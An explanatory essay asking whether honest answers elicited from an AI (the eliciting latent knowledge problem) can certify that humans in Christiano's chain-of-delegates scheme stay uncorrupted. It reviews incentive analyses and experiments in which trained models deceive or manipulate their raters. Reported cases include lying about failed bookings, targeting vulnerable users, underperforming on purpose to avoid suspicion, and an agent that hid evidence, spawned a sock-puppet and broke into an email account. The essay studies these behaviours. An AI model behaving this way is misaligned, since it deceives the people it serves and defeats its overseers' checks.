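# Whether honest answers to simple questions can certify that deliberating humans remain safe and uncorrupted

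## What would the honest answers have to certify?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. A model that predicts the world well may contain information that the people relying on it lack, and the problem is to train the model to report this information honestly when they ask. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its standard form.

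The appendices go further and suggest that if an AI answered simple factual questions honestly, people might be able to steer it without first writing down everything they value. The AI would keep people safe while they went on thinking, and the conclusions they eventually reached would decide which of the AI's plans were good. But if these deliberators have died, or if someone has talked them into views they would never have reached by themselves, their conclusions can't show which plans are good. So the honest answers must first establish that the deliberators are alive and haven't been manipulated in this way.

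### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond, to explain the basic problem. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the building's many actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them. The AI's core component is a predictor, a learned model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. Human judges rate samples of this predicted footage. Another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted footage rates highly. The judges don't need to understand the actions, which may be too intricate to follow.

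People who rely on the footage have to trust the camera. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or a plan puts a false picture in front of the lens, the footage can look just as it would if the AI had stopped the thief. More cameras make such tricks harder but don't rule them out. Sending a human inspector doesn't rule them out either. Christiano and colleagues treat the inspector as one more sensor, and they worry most about an AI that incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report itself. This case bears on the scheme described below, which relies heavily on people inside the predicted future.

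Still, the predictor's internal model must reflect the swap somehow, or the predictor could not forecast the footage correctly. To extract this latent knowledge, developers add a reporter, a part of the system that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the judges can reject the plan without knowing how the trick works. A reply in the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes a similar general hope, which is to train AI systems to take actions that people like and to use elicitation wherever the model has information that people need to judge.

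The trouble is in training the reporter. Developers can only grade answers where they know the truth, for example in runs where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would pass that training:

- An honest reporter translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space. The honest reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it counts as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country".
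- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

On easy cases the person would be right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. Once a plan is good enough to fool people, the reporters' answers differ. The human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, and the search again favours plans that fool the camera.

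In 2021 the authors hoped for significant progress within a year, but the difficulty remains. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system.

### Narrow and ambitious elicitation

Christiano and colleagues mostly want something modest, which they call narrow elicitation. It covers questions that people already understand and whose answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. Whether the diamond is still there has a clear answer if a thief has swapped it for a fake, but not if someone has replaced its atoms one at a time over many years. In the second case, they would accept either answer from the reporter.

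Narrow elicitation also doesn't require the AI to teach people anything. In the paper's example, overseers blame influenza on miasma (bad air), while the AI's model contains viruses. A narrow reporter need not explain germs to them. It may even attribute an event to chance when the real cause is beyond human understanding. When the subject is people rather than diamonds, what matters is causal history, the chain of events that explains why the humans on camera look well.

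Ambitious elicitation would go further by having the AI explain unfamiliar concepts or warn people that something they would disapprove of was influencing their decisions. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the training methods they explored could achieve this, so it is important to know whether narrow answers would be enough.

If an AI's honest answers are limited to narrow questions, people can't simply ask it "How good are the consequences of this plan?" To judge a distant future, they might need concepts that nobody has yet, for example to decide whether some alien form of life has moral value. Another option is to extract "human values" whole from the predictor, on the theory that a model which predicts people well must represent what they want. The forum post *If you're very optimistic about ELK then you should be...* describes this plan but calls it "kinda insane", because human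 values are so complex and have such fuzzy edges. It presents narrow questions as a stopgap that could keep people safe for a while.

### The chain of delegates

A stopgap can do more than delay the problem if people use the time to work out what they want. Christiano and colleagues base their proposal on this idea. It is one of several approaches that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity, in which developers define the AI's goal as whatever humans would conclude after reflection, rather than trying to list human values themselves.

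Suppose an AI is comparing many plans, each leading to its own possible future. Call the person using the AI today H₀. The 2021 procedure then runs as follows.

1. H₀ looks across the people in all those futures and picks a favourite delegate, H₁, to make the next judgement. Usually this will be H₀ a short time later, since people tend to trust near copies of themselves. It may also be someone else, for instance if H₀ is about to die or thinks another person wiser.
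2. H₀ chooses on local facts, roughly what happens over the next 24 hours. One candidate might be H₀ tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and another H₀ tomorrow if it does not. If the honest answers show that one of them got fed and the other missed a meal, H₀ will lean towards the one who ate. H₀ makes no attempt to calculate the long-run effects of the choice.
3. H₁ picks H₂ from the same set of futures, using the same kinds of questions. H₁ does not exist yet, so the AI has to predict what H₁ would choose.
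4. The process repeats many times and arrives at a late delegate, whom the authors call H_limit. The AI predicts how much H_limit would like each available action and scores the actions accordingly.

H₀ can judge whether tomorrow looks all right, even though H₀ cannot say what ought to happen in a thousand years. Later delegates will have had more time to learn, and each also has to make only a small judgement about whom to trust next. This chain of delegation lets H₀ give the AI a goal that covers things H₀ does not understand.

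The honest answers only confirm that a candidate is the person the footage shows and supply the local facts that the choice depends on. The judgement that a future is good comes from H_limit, through the AI's predictions about H_limit, and never from the answers themselves.

The authors offer the procedure as an illustration of why narrow answers may be enough, and they acknowledge its gaps. Because the future is uncertain, each person would be choosing a probability distribution over delegates, and someone has to decide how to combine their views. A delegate might find that there is no food for the night and wish the AI had acted differently the week before. The AI should account for that regret when it acts today, but the authors expect this to complicate the scheme considerably. The AI would also have to answer conditional questions, such as what a person would say next week if it took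 one action now and another later. It is unclear whether this is a reasonable demand.

This was Christiano's second attempt. His first, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), defined a goal mathematically. To his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it solved the control problem. In his short summary in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the AI adopts whatever values an emulated human eventually decides on in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources. The AI would need only to reason about the emulation's output, not run it, but readers doubted that it could. One suggested replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The goal would be mathematically the same, yet the AI could no longer infer from it even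 that torture is bad. Another reader wondered whether a person shut in a box with a moral question for the rest of their life might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano changed the definition largely because of such worries. The 2021 version requires predictions about people living in the real world, which a capable planner has to make anyway, and relies less on the opinions of hypothetical people in very strange circumstances.

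The 2012 deliberator was a mathematical object that nothing in the world could poison or flatter. The 2021 deliberators eat, read and argue in the same world in which the AI acts, so someone now has to check that they remain safe and uncorrupted.

### Why narrow answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues see "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because they think looking after humanity resembles looking after the diamond. As long as AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes the aim as giving people "time/space/safety" to work this out while the AI preserves their options. It adds that people themselves should decide when and how AI enters into their reflection, and should not have to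 accept its effects on their values just to stay competitive.

On this view, the checking should also be easy in the cases that matter. If the world is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy. If that is ever unclear, something has already gone wrong, so the AI does not need to judge borderline cases correctly.

They do not promise that the deliberation ends well. Small errors could add up along the chain, a risk they accept because people without AI run it too, every time they make a choice that affects who they will be tomorrow. They also attach four assumptions to the proposal:

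- It is relatively easy to keep humans safe and fairly happy, even while the AI pursues complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People are content with a future in which AI systems do the basics, by present moral standards, and otherwise mostly wait for future humans to work out what is good. Doing the basics must also be compatible with acquiring resources.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what humans want and what future humans will say.
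- The humans taking part are basically reasonable and can do basic reasoning about their own situation.

The assumptions about easy safety and about waiting come from an older idea. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that wins similar influence. Wei Dai objected in a comment that real people make mistakes an ideal strategist would not, and that an AI respecting those mistakes may lose ground to one that does not. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that serves what people would want on reflection, including flexible influence they can use later. But he shared part of the worry, giving the example of people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

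Narrow answers about the deliberators' welfare would not reveal that the AI working for them was falling steadily behind its rivals. Everyone could still be fed, free and clear-headed, and every answer about their safety would be true. Besides honesty, Christiano and colleagues need the AI to be as smart as any unaligned AI and to meet a minimum standard in reasoning about humans.

### What "certify" means

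To certify the deliberators, the answers must give enough reason to act as if the deliberators are safe and their judgement is their own. Checking whether they are alive, fed and free to go where they like is similar to checking whether the diamond is still in the vault. The diamond example has no equivalent for judgement, which is the deliberators' own if they reached it through thought, experience and influences they would accept. The answers don't have to prove either condition, and how strong the evidence must be depends on what the AI will do with the verdict. An irreversible plan requires stronger evidence than the choice of tomorrow's delegate.

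A check of this kind can go wrong by passing a corrupted process or by rejecting a sound one. For example, a woman might give up the religion she grew up in. In one future she does so after years of reading and long talks with friends. In another, an AI has tried thousands of arguments on a model of her and shown her the few that work. In both futures she is alive, well fed and at liberty, and would insist that nobody forced her. A check that covered only those points would pass both, even though an AI engineered her change of mind in the second. If the check instead treated any deep change of conviction as a warning sign, it would also reject the future in which she thought for herself.

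A check so strict that it rejects sound deliberation is harmful. The whole procedure depends on later delegates being wiser than earlier ones, and they cannot become wiser without changing their minds. An AI guided by such a check would favour futures in which people stay as they are.

A low rate of one kind of error means little by itself, since a check that rejects every process never passes a corrupted one. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how much more often sound processes pass than corrupted ones. Suppose the odds that a deliberation is sound are 9 to 1 before anyone asks a question. If 95% of sound processes would pass and only 5% of corrupted ones, a pass multiplies the odds by 19, to 171 to 1. If 95% of corrupted processes would also pass, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and a pass provides no evidence of soundness even if every answer is honest.

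Suppose that the reporter is honest and the predictor is accurate. The section on present systems covers whether any AI would give honest answers. Accuracy is a separate assumption because an honest report of a mistaken prediction is still wrong, and Friedl and colleagues define honesty and truthfulness separately for the same reason. Even then, Christiano and colleagues concede, someone who looks one day ahead can see that they have eaten and that nobody has shot them, but cannot necessarily tell whether "everything is going well".

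## Why would an AI scored on human verdicts try to change the humans?

An AI that ranks its plans by the deliberators' predicted conclusions has no separate measure of how good a future is. Those conclusions depend on both the state of the world and the state of the deliberators. A plan can therefore score well because it improves the world or because it makes the deliberators easier to please, and the score alone doesn't show which.

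Christiano and colleagues recognised this danger in their own proposal. They want the AI to gain resources and options that people can use later, which may require it to earn money against stiff competition. The AI could find it far easier to convince the future owners of those resources that things have gone well.

### Dividing effort between the world and the judges

Suppose a planner has 100 units of effort. It spends x units on improving the world and y units on the people who will judge the result, and their verdict is

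V = 10√x + 4√y, where x + y = 100.

The first term is the score the judges would give if the planner left them alone, and the second is what influence adds. The square roots represent diminishing returns, because the easiest gains come first. Influence is much less effective here, since putting all the effort into the judges gives a verdict of only 40, compared with 100 for putting it all into the world.

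The highest-scoring plan still uses some units on the judges. Taking one unit away from the world lowers the verdict by about 0.5 points, since √99 is almost as large as √100, while using that unit on the judges adds 4 points. Further transfers keep raising the verdict until one more unit would add the same amount in either place. This happens when 5/√x = 2/√y, which gives about x = 86 units for the world and y = 14 for the judges. The verdict rises from 100 to 107.7, but the part due to the state of the world falls from 100 to 92.8.

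If we replace the 4 in the formula with another number b, the judges receive a share b²/(100 + b²) of the effort. The table gives the best plan for several values of b.

| Strength of influence (b) | Effort spent on the judges | Points earned by the world | Total verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 98.1 | 102.0 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 92.8 | 107.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 44.7 | 223.6 |

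If an AI gets better at influencing people while its ability to improve the world stays the same, the verdicts become more favorable as the world gets worse. The table also shows that a check halving the strength of influence, from 4 to 2, would cut the effort the AI devotes to influencing the judges by almost three quarters, but not eliminate it.

The result depends on the shape of the returns. With constant returns (V = 10x + 4y), the planner would put everything into improving the world. It would do the same if influence had no effect below a high threshold. For example, if the first 20 units put into influencing the judges achieved nothing, the best mixed plan would score 96.3, less than the 100 available from honest work. Whether the planner has an incentive to influence people therefore depends on whether an easy way to influence the judges remains after the easy improvements to the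 world have run out.

An AI can change its judges without wanting to deceive them or planning to influence them, because choosing plans by total score favours any plan that happens to move the judges toward higher scores. Suppose an AI picks the highest-scoring of a thousand plans, each of which affects the world and, as a by-product, the judges. The two effects on the score are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 4 points. The winning plan will score about 35 points above the average plan, and nearly 5 of those points will typically come from its effect on the judges. That is the same 14% share as in the first example, although nothing in this system was aimed at the judges.

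An honest reporter doesn't prevent an AI from trying to change the humans who judge it, because the reporter answers questions about plans and doesn't choose them. Its answers help only if they lead people to reject the plans that would corrupt the judges.

### Four ways to act on the judges

The effort y could take very different forms. The most familiar is persuasion or deception, which changes what the judges believe. It includes outright lies, true statements that an AI selects for their effect, and arguments that it has tested on a model of the listener.

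An AI could also pressure the judges without changing their beliefs. It could threaten them for giving unfavourable verdicts. Dependence is a gentler form of pressure. If one AI runs a town's hospital, heating and payments, the residents have a reason to rate it favourably whatever they think of it, and after some years they may no longer be able to imagine living without it.

Altering the judges means acting on their bodies or surroundings instead of giving them reasons. Drugs, infections, sleep and diet can all affect judgement. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a virus that transforms people's long-term values but has few noticeable early effects.

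Finally, an AI could affect which people survive or are asked to judge. Suppose ten judges would score a plan 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 3, for an average of 6. If the two harshest critics move away, die or drop off the list, the average rises to 6.75, even though nobody has changed their mind or been lied to. In the chain of delegates, the AI also determines the candidates for each succession by choosing which plans to consider. Over several generations, its plans would affect who is born.

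### Incentives in causal diagrams

An AI can change people without having any incentive to do so. A delivery robot that blocks the pavement may put passers-by in a bad mood, but their mood doesn't help it make deliveries. Everitt, Carey and colleagues made this distinction between effects and incentives precise in *Agent Incentives* (2021), using causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has one node for the system's decision, one or more for its utility (the quantity it maximises) and others for the relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

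Their main example for this purpose is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The diagram therefore contains the path

posts → user's opinions → clicks.

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more utility. For instance, a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks might gain by making users more emotional, because it is easier to predict what emotional users will click on. To test whether the recommender has this incentive over a user's opinions, we suppose that the opinions were as they would be after some other choice of posts, while every other effect of the actual posts stayed the same. The incentive exists if this would change the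 expected number of clicks under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

Both halves of the path are necessary. The opinions that a user held before seeing any posts affect clicks too, but the recommender can't reach back and change them. And the passers-by have no arrow leading from their mood to the robot's utility. For an AI scored on the deliberators' conclusions, both halves are in place:

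plan → deliberators → verdict.

The diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The effort example has the same path when the entry cost is high, but the AI's best plan is then to leave the judges alone.

Removing an AI's incentive to change people also does not guarantee that they stay as they are. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe some parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what we want for them and easy to do harm by acting on them deliberately. A system with no incentive to control such beliefs may still shift them as a side effect. Whether this is dangerous depends on how well the beliefs withstand accidental pressure. Farquhar and colleagues compare the favourable case to a puzzle box, which opens easily for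 someone who presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Redesigning the objective to remove the incentive is one of the remedies discussed later.

### When the later self does the scoring

In the effort example, influence and judgement happen at the same time. In a long deliberation, an early change to the humans can raise the AI's score on every later verdict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically by letting a person's way of evaluating things change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

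In the simplest example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such material at first and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the AI is scored by how Bob feels at each step, the loss and the gain cancel over two steps, and over any longer period the best policy is to convert him. The objective sounds benign, since the AI is meant to please Bob as he is at each moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to optimising it, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

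Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would avoid the conversion if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer, the AI will feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their other example is a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a patient's unhealthy patterns of thought, even when he is about to question them, because he approved of them when the developers recorded his preferences.

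The mathematics doesn't determine which of the two Bobs should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that looks welcome, such as an AI offering piano lessons that a child hates at first and later treasures. A path from plan to judges to verdict therefore covers good teaching as well as corruption, and an AI barred from taking it altogether could not teach anyone.

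The chain of delegates lies between these two objectives. It gives the final say to a late self, but each earlier self chooses who comes next. Bob could refuse to hand over to the conspiracy theorist, but the chain protects him only against changes he can recognise one step ahead.

### Models trained on users' approval

Carroll and colleagues' analysis involved no trained models. Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would learn to influence their raters in practice. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round the researchers trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones. They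 used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all of them:

- In a booking service, the tool for buying tickets failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted support for habits such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
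- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Users who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and then rated the conversation more highly.
- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

The booking case is deception. The advice about harmful actions comes closer to changing the judge, because the better rating came from what the user had done and felt as well as from what the model had said.

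Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable. These users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them and encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity matched the original model's. A check on the average member of a deliberating group could likewise give excellent results while an AI manipulated the few whose votes were easiest to win.

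The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in ordinary safety training, but this made little difference even when it was 75% of the data. They had more success when another language model vetoed harmful conversations before they entered the training set. In the booking service, however, the model stopped lying about completed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Narrow factual questions could catch a lie about a booking, but remarks about the weather that discourage a traveller are much harder to classify. The training moved towards such remarks because the veto had blocked lying, which was easier.

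When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They note that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But it is consistent with the point that a system can learn to manipulate people without representing this as an attack on them.

These experiments show less about deliberation than the list of behaviours might suggest. No real users took part, and each conversation lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The models that played the users never changed, so the chatbot only found messages that a fixed rater would reward. It did not change a person's values so that they reach other conclusions years later. The results are also two years old, and the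 models were small, though similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### What later experiments added

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about eight billion parameters to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared pairs of messages, and the training reinforced the majority's favourite. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The researchers then used another model to check for deception and other harmful content, which rose in 18 of their 20 comparisons even though the trained models were instructed to stay truthful.

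The clearest case was Alibaba's Qwen model on social media. After training, its posts beat those of its earlier version in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But on the same task, Meta's Llama model gained approval while its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Although one version of Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, its sales barely rose. Training for approval often increased deception, but deception did not always explain the gain in approval.

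El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so what a model learns from simulated customers can carry over to human ones. But these participants judged finished texts, and their choices were not used in training.

Other evidence comes from sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model trusted it more, so training on their ratings could make models more flattering. People may then turn to these models more often and come to depend on them. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*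 (2026) makes a similar argument and points out that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

But a flattering model may not have learned flattery from its raters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every stage of training in three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. It found that sycophancy arose mainly in pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers. Both come before training on preferences. Sycophancy in a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence that optimising for approval produced it. The experiments by Williams and colleagues and by El and Zou are better evidence because they measured the same models before and after training on approval.

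### Models that follow the grader

A model can't aim at its judge's verdict unless it has some idea of what the judge rewards. It is hard to establish whether training produces models that act on such an idea, because a model trying to help and one trying to get a high score behave identically whenever helping earns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the reverse. Any difference in how the two copies then behave shows how far the model follows the grader.

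They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. An early snapshot broke it 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. If both had been tested only when they believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late snapshot would have looked more trustworthy.

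The snapshots in this experiment adapted to a grader they could not affect. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the same models would try to change the grader if they could, though they mention seizing control of the reward process as a possible extreme. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which the model adjusted its work to control what a checker would believe. It had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

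By November 2026 Christiano, who had helped to invent both the delegation scheme and the training of models on human ratings, was publicly warning about training on ratings. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called it a temporary fix. They objected that it gives a model an incentive to score highly but does not teach it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano added that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). According to Patel's (2026) summary of his views in *Paul Christiano*, better graders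 should help for a few more generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Christiano's main example in Toronto involved pressure on a real person. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. The project's maintainers were an obstacle. Field reports that the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email. This is a single incident, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. The agent's assignment was not to win the maintainers' approval, but it needed their approval to finish, so changing their opinion was a way to reach its goal.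 Christiano expects more capable systems to use the same method on a larger scale. In Gibbs's account, he warned that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other.

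## Do people notice when their judgement is shifted?

Psychologists have tested whether people notice when their judgement is being influenced, by secretly altering their answers and, more recently, by giving them AI assistants with a hidden slant. In most of these experiments, many participants either missed the influence or didn't mention it. If people could tell when an AI had shifted their judgement, the deliberators could report it themselves, and nobody would need an AI's honest answers to find out about it.

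### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) recounts that participants pointed out only 13% of these swaps. When they didn't point out a swap, they often explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

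*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions, since people may not care much which stranger's face they prefer. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be free to monitor e-mail to fight crime. A lightly glued slip of paper then came away from the form and exposed reversed versions of two statements next to the old ratings. Someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

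Some of these opinions were strong. The reversals that participants missed had moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when participants had chosen one end of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a later experiment, run during a Swedish general election. The researchers altered voters' answers on campaign issues so that the voters appeared to belong to the opposite political camp. Some then changed how they intended to vote.

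*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on whether such changes last. In the first, 140 people on a university campus took a political survey on a tablet, which moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. When they rated the same statements again a few minutes later, their opinions on the altered items had moved about 13 points out of 100 towards the false answers, compared with the unaltered items. After a week the difference was about 5 points. These averages include answers that people had corrected. Where people had accepted a false answer, 41% of their ratings were still on the wrong side of the scale a week later, compared with 12% for the unaltered items. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same pattern.

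Half of the participants also had to explain their answers aloud. Among people who accepted a false answer, giving reasons for it increased the immediate shift by about 10 points. This is a problem for the delegation scheme, which relies on people reasoning their way to better views. If an AI plants an opinion early in a deliberation, the reasoning that follows may strengthen it.

The political results have not held everywhere. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the Swedish election study in Argentina just before the 2015 presidential run-off. Magicians altered the answers of 56 people in the street, then told them that their views matched those of the candidate they opposed. None of them changed their vote. In an online version with 3,106 participants, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention,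 compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The country was deeply polarised, and some participants said that strong feelings kept them from voting for the other side. Participants also had less confidence in the altered answers than in their genuine ones, even when they did not correct the alteration.

| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Share of alterations that participants pointed out |
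|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Choice between two faces | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral opinions | 41% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Opinions on election issues, Sweden | At most 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in the street | Opinions on election issues, Argentina | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Opinions on election issues, Argentina | 45% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, first experiment | Opinions on policy | 48% |
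| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Choice between two colour photographs | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Choice between two faces | 60% |

The last column counts only what people said, and they may have noticed more. Grassi and colleagues tested this on 64 people. A computer showed the wrong picture for five seconds while a camera measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the experiment with colour photographs, the pupils widened at the swaps whether or not the participant said anything. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Of the ten people who had never spoken up, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for them. The evidence was weaker for faces, where participants identified only 29%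 of the swaps they had not mentioned.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are less blind to their own choices than the earlier studies suggested. This is convincing for pictures on a screen, but it explains the political results less well. Someone who had silently recognised a false answer would have little reason to agree with it a week later, but many of the Swedish participants did.

For the deliberators, failing to report a shift in judgement would be almost as bad as failing to notice it. Someone who senses that something is off, but takes it for normal and defends the altered view, will still tell an inspector that all is well. But many participants could identify the swaps once they knew what to look for, so people may report shifts more reliably if someone first tells them what has happened.

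### Writing with a slanted assistant

The choice blindness experiments worked by lying to people about what they had said. An AI can also shift opinions by helping people write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how their sentences might continue and was set up either to praise social media or to criticise it.

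People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistants shifted opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. This is a small effect, but the task took only about six minutes.

The researchers then asked whether the suggestions had been balanced and whether the assistant had changed the writer's thinking or argument. The answers depended on whether the assistant shared the writer's opinion:

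| | Noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced | Thought the assistant had influenced them |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed with the writer | 10% | 34% |
| Assistant disagreed with the writer | 30% | 20% |

Writers who disagreed with the assistant noticed its slant more often but were less likely to think it had affected them. They may have assumed that an argument they recognised as one-sided would not influence them.

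One weakness of this experiment is that the researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up with 2,582 participants, in which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues corrected this. In one of its two experiments, they recorded opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. Participants' views moved from that baseline towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. In the other experiment, about standardised testing in schools, views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, and it was larger than the shift from reading the same arguments as a list.

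Roughly three-quarters of the people who had a slanted assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most of them firmly denied that it had influenced their thinking. The study measured only short-term effects, and the assistants ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old. On longer contact, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves.

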